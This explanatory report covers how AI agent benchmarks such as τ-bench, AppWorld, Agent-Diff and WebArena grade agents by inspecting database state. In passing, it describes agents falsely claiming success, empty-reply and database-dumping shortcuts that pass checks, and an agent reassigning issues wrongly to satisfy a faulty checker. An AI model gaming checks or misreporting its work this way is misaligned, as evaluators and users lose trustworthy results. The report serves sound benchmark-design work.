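# Agent environments whose outcomes can be checked from their own state

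## What makes an agent's work checkable

An AI agent is a language model that operates software on someone's behalf. A person makes a request, and the model chooses an action, such as clicking, typing or calling a program's interface. The software responds, and the model chooses again until it stops and writes a closing message. The agent's environment is the software, including its data, its controls and its rules for what each action changes. The environment's state is everything it stores at a given moment, such as database rows, files and settings, whether or not it shows on screen. A trajectory is the record of one run, from the first action to the closing message.

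After an agent finishes a task, someone has to decide whether it succeeded. People can read the trajectory, but that is slow, so developers often give the job to a learned judge, a second language or vision model. The alternative is to check the state the agent left behind. If the task was to refund an order, a short program can check whether the shop's database contains the refund. Microsoft's *Echoverse*, a system for building practice applications for agents, controls the database under each application, so it can define success by what that database contains instead of by a model's reading of a screenshot.

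*WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark of this kind, with five small databases (calendar, inbox, web analytics, customer records and project board), 26 tools and 690 office tasks. It grades a run by comparing the final state of the databases with the state a correct run would leave. Some earlier benchmarks compared the agent's function calls with a reference list. Under that rule, an agent that mistyped a project board's name, read the error message and corrected itself could fail for the extra call, even though the result was right.

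### Environment and check, written down

Researchers commonly write an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The name is worse than the thing, which has five parts:

- S, the set of states the environment can be in;
- A, the set of actions open to the agent;
- O, the set of observations the agent can get back, such as a tool's reply or a screenshot;
- T, the transition rule, a function S × A → S × O that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state and an observation;
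- s₀, the starting state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the environment got there. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives observations, not the state itself. Ordinary software can be described in these terms. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate environments in which the state is a database, the actions are tool calls, the observations are what the tools return, and the transition rule is the Python code behind the tools.

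An agent may see very little of the state it acts on. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the example of an agent in a company's digital workspace. The agent updates a customer record and gets back a success message or an error. The state is the whole workspace, which may include millions of files, along with service configurations and logs. A judge who reads only the trajectory sees no more of this state than the agent did.

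Some environments also involve chance. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks in which a language model plays the customer. The customer's replies can vary from run to run, so T gives probabilities instead of a single outcome. Ordinary code still governs the databases, and every run of a task starts from the same s₀.

A state check is a function V(s₀, sₙ, y) that returns a pass, a fail or a score, where s₀ is the start state, sₙ is the state after the agent's n actions and y is its final answer. The check needs the start state as well as the end state to detect collateral change, meaning changes that were not part of the task. Without the start state, a program cannot tell whether the agent deleted a row or the row was never there. The check also needs the final answer, because some tasks, such as answering "How many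 meetings do I have on Thursday?", should change nothing. Styles and Miller (2026) concede in *WorkBench Revisited* that comparing databases can't grade such questions.

Designers differ on how to combine several conditions. Li and colleagues multiply yes-or-no checks, V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ, so a single zero fails the run. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of desktop software, also reports the fraction of checks that pass, which gives credit for half-finished work. With either method, the checks often use a state diff, the list of differences between the starting and ending states. *Agent-Diff* (2026) defines it table by table: rows that exist only at the end are inserts, rows that exist only at the start are deletes, and rows with the same key but different contents are updates.

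### Moving a meeting

Take the request "move Thursday's meeting with Ana to Friday at 10", on Monday 7 December 2026. The calendar is a table with the same columns as WorkBench's. Before the run it contains three events:

| ID | Event | Participant | Start | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Budget review | ana@example.com | Thu 10 Dec, 14:00 | 30 |
| 42 | Design sync | ben@example.com | Thu 10 Dec, 15:00 | 60 |
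| 43 | Budget follow-up | ana@example.com | Mon 14 Dec, 09:00 | 30 |

After a correct run one cell is different:

| ID | Event | Participant | Start | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Budget review | ana@example.com | Fri 11 Dec, 10:00 | 30 |
| 42 | Design sync | ben@example.com | Thu 10 Dec, 15:00 | 60 |
| 43 | Budget follow-up | ana@example.com | Mon 14 Dec, 09:00 | 30 |

The check takes four lines:

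```
def check(start, end, answer):
    expected = copy(start)
    expected.events[41].start = "2026-12-11 10:00"
    return end == expected
```

The checker copies the starting state, makes the one change the user asked for, and tests whether the agent's end state matches the result. The agent may drag the calendar event, edit a form or call the calendar's interface, and it may make mistakes as long as it undoes them. The checker does not use the agent's answer in this task.

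Now suppose the agent opens Friday's page, creates a new half-hour event called "Budget review" with Ana at 10:00, sees it appear, and reports that it has moved the meeting. The last screenshot shows the right meeting at the right time, but event 41 is still on Thursday at 14:00 and the table has a new row 44, so Ana has two meetings. The state diff is one insert instead of one update, so the check returns false.

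The last screen is not enough to judge by, though a careful judge with the whole trajectory might have noticed that the agent pressed "new event" and never touched the old one. Wei and colleagues describe the same problem in a spreadsheet task, where an agent typed two words into one cell instead of putting them in two adjacent cells, and the sheet looked about right at screenshot resolution. The agent's own report is not enough either. In *MobileGym*, a simulated phone for testing agents, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) separately count "False Complete" runs, in which the agent declares success without having achieved it.

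### Five properties

The four-line check works only if the calendar starts from a fixed state, can be reset exactly, has state that the check can read, keeps runs isolated from each other, and makes failures observable.

The number 41 and the date in the check are correct only for this calendar. If it had a second Thursday meeting with Ana, the request would be ambiguous. The starting state must also include the current date, because "Thursday" doesn't identify a day without it. WorkBench fixes the current date at 30 November 2023, but its designers still miscounted the cutoff in some "last N days" tasks by one day, which shifted the answer key. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of training tasks for agents that use computers, defines each task as an instruction, a reproducible initial state and a reward function.

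Exact reset matters whenever a task is run more than once. After a successful run, there is no Thursday meeting with Ana left to move. The next agent faces an impossible request, and a check that looked only at event 41's final time would pass an agent that did nothing. Repeated runs are hard to avoid because agents are erratic. Li and colleagues ran every model 20 times on every task and found that Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts but succeeded in all 20 on only 47.5% of the tasks. Those figures would mean little if changes from one attempt carried over to the next. Wu and colleagues point out that many actions in everyday phone apps, such as sending a message or transferring money, can't be undone.

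Live commercial services mostly lack state that a checker can read. Android's debugging tools give little access to an app's balances and orders, and the relevant data is scattered across proprietary storage, caches and remote servers. Real websites have logins, rate limits and content that changes by itself, so CUA-Gym uses 94 purpose-built imitation web applications instead. WorkBench avoids Gmail for similar reasons. Agents are therefore often tested on replicas, which can be simpler than the originals. Styles and Miller acknowledge this limitation in their own inbox of 500 emails.

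Two agents working in the same calendar at the same time would make each other's grades unreliable. If one moves Ana's meeting while the other books a dentist appointment, the comparison attributes the appointment to the first agent as a collateral change. Li and colleagues therefore require that two attempts share no database rows, cached tool state or side effects. CUA-Gym confines every change, upload and reset to one session, so many runs can use the same imitation application in parallel.

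When failures are observable, a grader can tell whether the agent or the environment was at fault. Suppose the calendar's server times out while saving. If the agent gets an error message, it can try again, and the grader can later see from the log that the server was at fault. If the reply is "saved", the agent has no reason to retry and fails the check because of the server's error. A good error message can also help the agent recover. In the WorkBench case above, the tool replied that the board "Front End" did not exist but "Front end" did. Half-finished writes are a worse problem, because a call can report failure and still change something. The construction protocol in *HERA* (2026), a work on when agents should decline to act, therefore requires each tool's error behaviour to be declared and includes automated checks for unintended writes and partial updates after failed calls.

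Some faults come from outside the agent's reasoning. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) classes unstable networks, half-loaded pages, surprise pop-ups and changed database layouts as environment errors, and argues that such small disturbances compound in long tasks. *Agent World Model* gives these faults a separate verdict, "Environment Error", alongside completed, partially completed and agent error, which a grader limited to pass and fail cannot do.

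### How a grader goes wrong

A false positive is a failed run that the grader passes. For example, a check that only searched for some event with Ana on Friday at 10 would pass the duplicate meeting above. A false negative is a successful run that the grader fails. If the agent deletes event 41 and creates an identical event on Friday, which gets the ID 44, the user's calendar looks exactly as requested, but the four-line check fails the run.

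Whether that verdict is wrong depends on what event 41 contained. If it held notes or guests' replies, the agent destroyed them and should fail. If it held only the five columns, the check is too strict. Whoever writes the check has to decide beforehand which case applies, and also has to exclude fields that change in every run, such as a "last modified" time, or no agent will ever pass.

A broken task is one that no agent can complete as set, because the instructions, the environment or the reference answer is faulty. Styles and Miller found several such faults when they returned to their benchmark after two years. One task told the agent to push a meeting back by two hours but also forbade meetings that end after 6pm. The answer key had the meeting end at 6:30pm, so a model that correctly refused was marked as failing. Other tasks asked who had the most or fewest tasks, but agents couldn't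 find out because the search tool returned at most five results and no tool listed the people. GPT-4 scored 49% on the original version and 57% on the corrected one. That eight-point difference is large compared with the gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 on the corrected version, which is under three points.

To find out how often a grader errs, researchers have people grade the same runs and compare. Plain percentage agreement flatters the grader when most runs end the same way. If 80 of 100 runs are failures, a grader that fails everything agrees with the humans 80% of the time and has told them nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

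κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the grader and the humans each pass a run. The grader that fails everything has pₒ = 0.8 and pₑ = 0.8, so κ = 0. A second grader passes 20 runs, including 15 of the 20 that the humans passed, so it agrees with them on 90 of the 100 runs. Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so κ = 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative κ.

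Kappa depends on the success rate as well as on agreement. With the same 90% agreement but an even split of passes and failures, kappa would be 0.8, so values from benchmarks with very different success rates aren't directly comparable. Kappa also treats false positives and false negatives alike, which is a reason to report both rates alongside it.

### Verdicts and training

State checks and learned judges are two sources of verdicts, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way of training that uses verdicts. Discussions of agents often blur this distinction by treating "verifiable rewards" and "model judges" as alternatives. In RLVR, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. That program can be a state check, as in CUA-Gym, but the same check can also be used in a benchmark that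 involves no training. Some systems combine a state check with a learned judge. *Agent World Model* uses code to compare the database before and after the run, then has a language model read the result together with the trajectory and give the final verdict, out of concern that brittle code alone would produce false positives and false negatives.

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. The usual method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored a model's outputs with a second model that had learned human preferences. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced the preference model with a verification function for mathematics problems and for instructions that a program can check. It credits earlier work that had done this for mathematics alone. Mathematics and code were the natural first subjects because a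 program can compare an answer with the known one or run code against a test suite, as *DéjàQ* (2026) summarises the practice. An agent's work in an office application has no such answer key until someone builds an environment with a readable state.

The best-known argument for making tasks checkable is in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei. Wei observed that many tasks, such as sudoku, are far easier to check than to do, and that preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases makes every later check easier. A state check is preparation of this kind. He proposed a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He broke verifiability into objective truth, speed, the ability to check many solutions at once, low noise, and a reward that ranks solutions by quality. He also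 predicted that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify.

Wei's evidence was that AI had so far solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of these are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as he says, it is hard for a benchmark to become popular if it is hard to verify. WorkBench fits his prediction well. Its best score rose from 43% in 2024 to 98% in 2026, partly because of the corrections and perhaps partly because its answer keys have always been public. Thinkingbox is just as checkable, but in August 2026 its best model still failed a third of the attempts.

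## Service APIs graded on the final database: τ-bench, AppWorld and Agent-Diff

State checks are simplest to write for an agent that works through an API, the set of functions a service offers to other programs. The agent calls these functions instead of reading screens and clicking, and any changes it makes are stored in a database that the grader can inspect afterwards.

### A customer, a policy and a goal state

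*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates two businesses for customer-service agents. The shop has 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks. The airline has 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. In each task, a language model plays a customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the database. The tools enforce some of the policy, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply the rest itself, such as working out how many bags a customer must pay for based on their membership tier and cabin.

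One of the shop's customers, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. If she can only do one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The annotators recorded the single database change that this request should lead to, which is the return of the bottle. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the final database with the one that the recorded change would produce, and searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The reward is

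r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the two databases are identical and r_output is 1 if the messages contain the required text.

Grading on the final database works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. If the customer's instruction doesn't say which card to use, two equally good conversations can leave the database in different states. Yao and colleagues therefore drafted each instruction, then repeatedly ran an agent on it, read the trajectory and revised the instruction until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected the ones that agents rarely or never solved.

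A pass still doesn't prove that the agent followed the policy. The shop's agents must get an explicit "yes" before they change an order, but an agent that skips this step ends with the same database. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that r = 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success.

They also introduced a measure of reliability, pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate is

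pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts has a pass^1 of 0.75, a pass^2 of 15/28, or about 0.54, and a pass^8 of 0. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and for the same agent pass@2 is about 0.96. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can test several candidate programs and keep one that works. A customer gets only one conversation. In mid-2024 GPT-4o solved 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Thinkingbox's count of tasks solved in all 20 attempts is a pass^20.

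### What the successors changed

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the customer tools too. In its new telecom tasks, the customer has a simulated phone that the agent can't operate. In one task, the phone has no service because it is in airplane mode and its SIM card is loose. The agent has to talk the customer through both repairs, and the grader then checks the phone's state to confirm whether it is connected.

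A program assembles these tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with functions that create it, functions that repair it and assertions that test the result. The program confirms that the assertions hold only after the last repair. It produced 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 34% of these, compared with 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. Its success rate was 18 points higher when it could operate the phone itself, so much of the difficulty lay in guiding the customer.

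The phone also constrains the simulated customer's behavior, which matters because a state check blames the agent for the customer's mistakes. Annotators found that the customer model made an error serious enough to prevent success in 13% of airline conversations and 12% of shop conversations, but in only 6% of telecom ones. The telecom grading is weaker in one respect, because it uses only the assertions. An agent could restore the signal, switch on roaming that nobody asked for, and still pass.

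Barres and colleagues also reviewed and rewrote the shop and airline tasks. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version published in October, reports that the revised benchmark still contains tasks that no agent can solve and tasks with more than one correct end state, and that the benchmark's way of combining scores overestimates some models. *τ-Voice* (2026) moves the setting to spoken conversation. In the hardest successor, *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a coding agent has to build the customer-service agent. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues give the coding agent a business's records, a client to question and a budget, then test what it builds on simulated customers. In September 2026 the best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 23.9% of those simulations across 53 tasks.

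### Unit tests on a database: AppWorld

Comparing whole databases requires a complete goal state. AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, instead uses unit tests, short programs that each test one condition. It simulates nine everyday apps, including versions of Amazon, Gmail, Venmo and Spotify. *ProST* (2025) reports that AppWorld has 457 API functions and 101 database tables, with about 370,000 rows describing around 100 fictional people. The agent writes code that calls the functions, and a typical task takes about ten calls.

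According to *HyperAgent* (2026), the tests check whether the requested changes happened, whether anything else changed, and whether the agent's answer matches the reference, if the task has one. An agent that buys the right shirt but also empties the customer's wish list should fail the second check.

AppWorld has 750 tasks, made from 250 scenarios with three variants each. A scenario might be "buy me a shirt", with a different colour and size in each variant. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) explains that a program for each scenario prepares the starting state and defines the tests. AppWorld reports both the share of tasks solved and the share of scenarios in which the agent solved all three variants. The second measure is similar to pass^k, but it varies the task instead of repeating it. According to *When Should Agents Think?* (2026), the released training and development sets have 90 and 57 tasks,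 not the 105 and 60 stated in the original paper. The two test sets still have 168 and 417 tasks.

Unit tests can express almost any condition, but they check only the conditions someone thought to include. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) audits 48 of AppWorld's state-changing tasks for collateral changes that the tests miss. The audit needs a reference solution that passes the tests and a way to read the side effect without relying on those tests.

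### Every change needs an explanation: Agent-Diff

*Agent-Diff* specifies the changes each task should produce, and any other change fails the run. The benchmark has 224 tasks on replicas of four commercial services: Slack for messaging, Box for files, Linear for project management and Google Calendar. The agent sends requests to what look like the real services' addresses, and the test system redirects them to the replicas. A replica has to match the real service's replies only for the requests that the tasks involve, and its builders test this against the live APIs.

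Each expected change names a table, a type of change, conditions on the fields, and a count. The author can also list fields to ignore. The score for a task is

s = clean × (number of expected changes found)

where clean is 1 if every change in the state diff matches an expected one or affects only ignored fields, and 0 otherwise. An agent that makes three of four expected changes gets three points out of four. If it also renames an unrelated file, it gets none. To pass outright, a run needs all the expected changes and a clean diff.

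In February 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest score of nine models, 88.1 out of 100, and passed 76% of its runs. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest score, 38.0, and passed 29%. Because the score includes partial credit, it can rank models differently from the pass rate. Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Flash, 74.9 against 73.8, but passed only 52% of its runs, while Gemini passed 67%.

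The agents had no documentation in these runs, so they had to rely on what they remembered of the APIs or learn by trial and error. Box introduced a set of functions called Hubs in July 2025, after most of the models' training data ended. Supplying the documentation raised scores on Hub tasks by 19 points and on other Box tasks by about 3. Replicas of well-known services therefore partly test the model's memory of those services.

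*Agent-Diff* also criticises τ-bench for checking only the target state and missing unrelated changes. But τ-bench's published rule requires the final database to be identical to the goal database, so an extra row anywhere fails the run. The criticism applies instead to the telecom tasks of τ²-bench.

### One changed flight, three state diffs

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move her from Friday's 9:00 flight to Denver to the 17:00 one, and to charge the $40 difference to her card. Her reservation is R7, and the flights are HX110 and HX118. Three agents try it:

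| Run | State diff | Strict | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | R7 flight: HX110 → HX118; new payment: R7, $40 | pass | pass |
| Incomplete | R7 flight: HX110 → HX118 | fail | fail |
| Correct plus upgrade | R7 flight: HX110 → HX118; new payment: R7, $40; R7 cabin: economy → business | fail | pass |

A strict diff passes a run only if the agent's changes, leaving out ignored fields, exactly match the expected changes. A tolerant diff also passes runs with extra changes, as long as every expected change is present. Both fail the incomplete run because it lacks an expected change, even though the customer's booking page would show the right flight.

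The third run gives away a business-class seat at the airline's expense, so strictness is right here. It is also right wherever an extra change costs somebody money, deletes something or sends a message, and when the correct outcome is no change at all. In that last case, E is empty and every D contains it, so a tolerant diff passes any run, including one that cancels the reservation.

A strict diff can fail correct results when the request leaves room for choice. If the customer had asked for "any flight on Friday evening", several end states would be correct, but a check against a single goal state would fail most of them. Real software also makes changes on its own, such as saving a draft or writing a log entry, and whoever writes a strict check has to list them all. Microsoft's Echoverse uses a more tolerant check.

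*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 149 cases in which checks written by language models had rejected correct work. In 109 of them, the check mishandled an identifier or the way the service represented a value. In another eight it left out a legitimate alternative, and in seven it demanded an exact match where none was needed. In only nine did it require something to stay unchanged when the instruction didn't. The 149 cases come from 22 programs, so the proportions are rough, but they suggest that most false negatives have little to do with side effects. A check can be strict about side effects and still accept different representations of the same result.

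How much tolerance a check should allow is sometimes a matter of opinion. Ning and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra review 195 end states without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. It reached a definite verdict on 192 and agreed with the benchmark on 191 of those. They disagreed on a task that called for a label for hardware failures, where the agent had left a second, unused label that also matched. The benchmark failed the run, but GPT-6 Astra would have passed it.

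### The agent that does nothing

Some τ-bench customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the goal database is the same as the starting one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent returning empty replies also leaves the database unchanged. It passes 38% of the airline tasks, on which GPT-4o had scored 35%, and 6% of the shop tasks.

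They found a second shortcut in the text search. For 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of shop tasks, the required text appears word for word in the database, so an agent can pass the search by printing the entire database. With both shortcuts, an agent that understands nothing can pass 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks.

The do-nothing agent's 38% makes other scores hard to interpret. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on the 50 airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 54%, GPT-5 at medium effort 30%, o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%. At least seven of the 14 scored below the do-nothing agent. Those models may still have solved some tasks that required changes to the database, but the single percentage doesn't show how many.

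A strict diff doesn't help, because the expected diff is empty. Zhu and colleagues offer a checklist for benchmark designers. For state comparisons, they ask that the goal state be complex enough that trivial changes don't reach it, that the comparison cover irrelevant as well as relevant data, and that the accepted states include every one a successful run could produce. They also ask designers to report suitable baselines. The easiest baseline to run is an agent that does nothing, and reporting its score would have exposed the problem at once.

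When the agent should refuse, though, the goal state can't be made more complex, because it is the same as the starting state. The grader has to check something else, such as the agent's messages or its record of tool calls. τ²-bench lets a task's author require that the agent tell the customer certain facts, that it make certain calls, or that the conversation meet a condition written in ordinary language. But these checks again grade how the agent worked, which state checks were meant to avoid. *AppWorld-UL* similarly extends AppWorld, with tasks that are impossible, underspecified or in need of the user's confirmation.

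### A check that remembers the old answer

The calendar check in the previous section works for only one starting state. That is acceptable in a benchmark that always restores the same snapshot, but a company that wants to check the same kind of task every day needs a program that computes the right answer from that day's starting state.

Ning and colleagues tested whether model-written checks can do this. Using *Agent-Diff*'s replicas, they had two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, each write two checks for 48 tasks. They told the models in the prompt that the starting data would vary and that the check had to read it afresh. They then froze the code and, keeping the instruction the same, changed the starting state so that the correct outcome was different.

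One instruction is to assign the garden plot "B3" to Rashida and keep the plot's initial status. That status was Active when Pro wrote its checks, but Dormant in the changed state. One of Pro's two checks had stored the word "Active", so it rejected runs that correctly left the plot Dormant and accepted a run that wrongly set it to Active. The other check compared the status before and after the run, and was right in both cases.

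Most checks still worked after the state changed. Of Flash's 96 checks, 89 graded every test outcome correctly in the original state and 83 did so in the changed one. For Pro, the numbers were 83 and 81. Changes to unrelated data altered no verdicts. Of the new checks written for the changed state, 85 were fully correct for Flash and 87 for Pro. For both models, the difference in average accuracy between old and new checks was within the margin of error. Remembered answers are therefore a real but fairly small fault, and more of the checks were already wrong in the original state.

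Even a few bad checks do damage if an agent acts on their verdicts. In a second experiment, an agent could stop only when a check accepted its work, and a rejection sent the agent back to work. Each check was tried twice, from two saved points in an agent's run. Both tries produced correct work for 32 of the 33 checks that had graded the changed state without error, but for only 1 of the 11 that had made an error. In one run, the agent had correctly assigned issues to the current "Backend" team, but the check still used the old team's identifier and rejected the work. The agent then moved two issues to the old team, and the check accepted the result.

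Telling the agent twice to keep checking its work did better than using the checks. When agents were interrupted partway through a task, the reminders led to correct work in 20 of 22 cases with Flash and 22 of 22 with Pro, compared with 17 and 16 with the checks. The rejection message gave no reasons, so a check that explained what was wrong might do better.

Ning and colleagues also compared the checks with a learned judge that could query the service's API before and after the run. On 36 tasks involving collections of items, the programs Flash wrote erred mostly by rejecting correct end states. They accepted 77.8% of the correct end states and 3.5% of the failed ones. When Flash acted as the judge, it accepted 98.6% of the correct end states but also 31.7% of the failed ones, so its errors were mostly false positives.

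### When there is no database

All of these benchmarks need a working backend, which takes a lot of labour to build. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) cite AppWorld, which took 14 months and roughly 100,000 lines of code. At the payments company PayPal, they tried to build a method that would still compare end states but wouldn't need a database.

Their method starts from a written scenario that gives the customer's goal, the facts the customer knows, the initial contents of the imaginary database, the expected final contents and the behaviour expected of the agent. One language model plays the customer, and others play the tools, inventing replies that fit the scenario. After each tool call, another model reads the whole conversation so far and writes down what the database would now contain, which is called the proxy state. For example, if a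 tool reports that it added $200 to a balance, the model raises the proxy balance by $200, but it leaves the balance unchanged if the tool reports a failure. At the end, a judge model compares the proxy state and the agent's messages with the scenario.

Chuang and colleagues call this "verifiable" because the scenario and the proxy state are written out for anyone to inspect. In this report's terms it is a learned judge, so its reliability has to be measured like any other judge's. Three annotators examined 50 intermediate proxy states and found 92% correct. An error rate of 8% per state could matter in a conversation with many tool calls. The model works out each state from the full history instead of updating its last answer, which is meant to keep errors from accumulating.

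The paper's headline claim is that people and the judge agree on the final verdict more than 90% of the time. Two experts and the judge all agreed on 82.7% of verdicts about whether the agent had reached the customer's goal. They agreed on 94.7% of verdicts about whether the simulated customer had made something up, and on the same share for the simulated tools. The average of the three figures is 90.7%, which may be the source of the headline claim, but the relevant figure for grading agents is 82.7%. That figure requires all three parties to agree, so the judge's agreement with either expert alone could be higher. The arithmetic is also wrong somewhere, since the sample was 50 conversations and 82.7% of 50 is not a whole number.

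The choice of judge affects the scores as well. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced the original judge, GPT-5's success rate at high effort fell from 86% to 76%, and a small Qwen model's fell from 66% to 54%. When Gemini also played all the simulated parts, the two rates rose to 87% and 65%. The order of the five agents tested was the same each time, so the method can show which of two agents is better, but not how often either succeeds.

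## Web applications: how WebArena's checks failed and were repaired

In a web application, an agent clicks through pages instead of calling functions. A grader can still check the database behind the pages, but it can also check the agent's written answer, the URL or the text on the page. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for web agents, uses all of these checks, and later audits have measured how often its grades are wrong.

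Zhou and colleagues built realistic copies of websites that anyone can host, rather than using live ones. The shop has about 90,000 products and runs on Magento, which real online shops also use. The forum runs on Postmill, an open-source counterpart of Reddit, and has 127,390 posts. The environment also includes a copy of the code host GitLab with 300 repositories, an administration site for an online store, a map of the north-eastern United States and an offline Wikipedia. The agent starts out logged in as a user with a history, such as more than 35 orders on the shop in two years.

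WebArena has 812 tasks, made from 241 templates. In 2023 the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.4% of them, while computer science students completed 78.2% of a sample. By October 2025, an agent from the company H had reached 69.6%, according to *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025).

### Strings, addresses and page contents

For question-answering tasks, WebArena's grader compares the agent's answer with a reference answer in one of three ways. An exact match requires identical text. A "must include" match requires the reference to appear in the answer. A "fuzzy" match uses a language model to check whether the two mean the same thing.

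Some tasks only ask the agent to find a page, so the grader checks the browser's address. For "Checkout merge requests assigned to me", the address must be that of the GitLab page listing the user's merge requests.

For tasks that change something, a short program locates the relevant content with a database query, a call to the site's API or a selection from the page, then checks it for certain words. One task is to post a question on the forum about "whether I need a car in NYC". The program finds the latest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" and its body contains "a car in NYC". This checks the site's state, but through the page that displays it.

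A few tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't publish, and the right answer is "N/A". The success rates that Zhou and colleagues published imply that there are 36 of these. An agent that always answered "N/A" would therefore pass 4.4% of the benchmark, while the weakest model they tested scored 5.05%. Doing nothing passed a much larger share of τ-bench's airline tasks.

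The fuzzy match uses a language model, GPT-4, as a judge. Zhou and colleagues compared 40 of GPT-4's decisions with their own and agreed with 39. Of the 82 tasks that needed the model, 49 had a date or a length of time as the answer, so it was mostly used to match different formats of the same answer, such as "2h58min" and "2:58". *WebChoreArena* (2025), which reuses WebArena's grading methods, replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, and Andreux and colleagues took a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. WebArena scores from different papers therefore don't always come from the same grader.

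### How a text match goes wrong

One task asks for the monthly count of successful orders from January to May 2023. The correct counts are 12, 7, 5, 9 and 5. Suppose the grader searches for the exact text "January: 12" and an agent answers "Jan: 12", followed by the other months. The grader fails the answer, even though the agent read the right report and gave the right number.

Now suppose the grader only requires the answer to contain "12". If the agent misreads the report and answers "112", the wrong answer passes because "112" contains "12".

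An agent can also pass by giving more information than the task asks for. Another task gives a phone number and asks for the customer's name and email address. The grader checks whether "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" appear anywhere in the answer, so an agent could pass by pasting the whole customer list, without working out whose number it is.

The forum check can pass a wrong post and fail a reasonable one. A post saying "I'm selling a car in NYC" would pass if it were in the right forum, because it contains the required words. A post asking "Is it worth owning a car if I live in NYC?" would fail, although it asks roughly what the user wanted to know.

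Checking the address of the page an agent reached doesn't show whether the agent did anything with that page. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* describes an agent that was supposed to retrieve some data but only opened the page containing it. WebArena passed the run because it checked only the address.

### What WebArena Verified changed

In *WebArena Verified*, El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 812 WebArena tasks, along with their reference answers and checks. The business software company ServiceNow distributes the repaired benchmark, which keeps the original websites but replaces most of the grading.

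Agents must now answer in JSON, a text format with named fields. The fields give the type of work the agent did (retrieving, changing or navigating), the outcome, and any data the user asked for. In the order-count task, each month and its count have separate fields. The grader converts values to a standard form before comparing them, so "Jan" and "January" both become "january", and 12 can no longer match 112. The grader uses the type-of-work field to catch the agent that only opened the page. Error codes replace "N/A", so an agent has to state whether it found nothing or lacked permission.

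El hattami and colleagues also removed the language model from the grader. Where they could, they added the required format to the instruction. They rewrote questions that were too open for that, as ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains. For example, "What are the main criticisms of this product?" became a request to list the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can grade the new question exactly. But an agent can answer it by filtering on stars, without understanding the complaints, and a detailed criticism in a three-star review no longer counts.

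To check navigation and changes, the new grader reads a recording of the traffic between the browser and the website. According to ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, it examines the addresses the browser requested, the pages those requests came from and the status codes the site returned. It no longer depends on page layout, so a redesign is less likely to break it. It also works without the websites, so researchers can regrade old runs after correcting a check.

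*WebArena Verified* says in its abstract that it verifies "backend state" for tasks that change something, but its released grader relies on the agent's recorded requests. A request shows that the agent asked for a change but doesn't show whether the database contains it. Some websites return a success code even when the page shows that the form was rejected.

This method also makes the grade depend on how the agent did the task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents Baya, an agent that can create the requested forum post without sending the browser request that the grader checks for, so the grader doesn't detect the post. Baya's developers therefore kept the reworded instructions but went back to WebArena's original outcome checks for many tasks. WorkBench's designers objected to grading agents on a list of function calls for the same reason.

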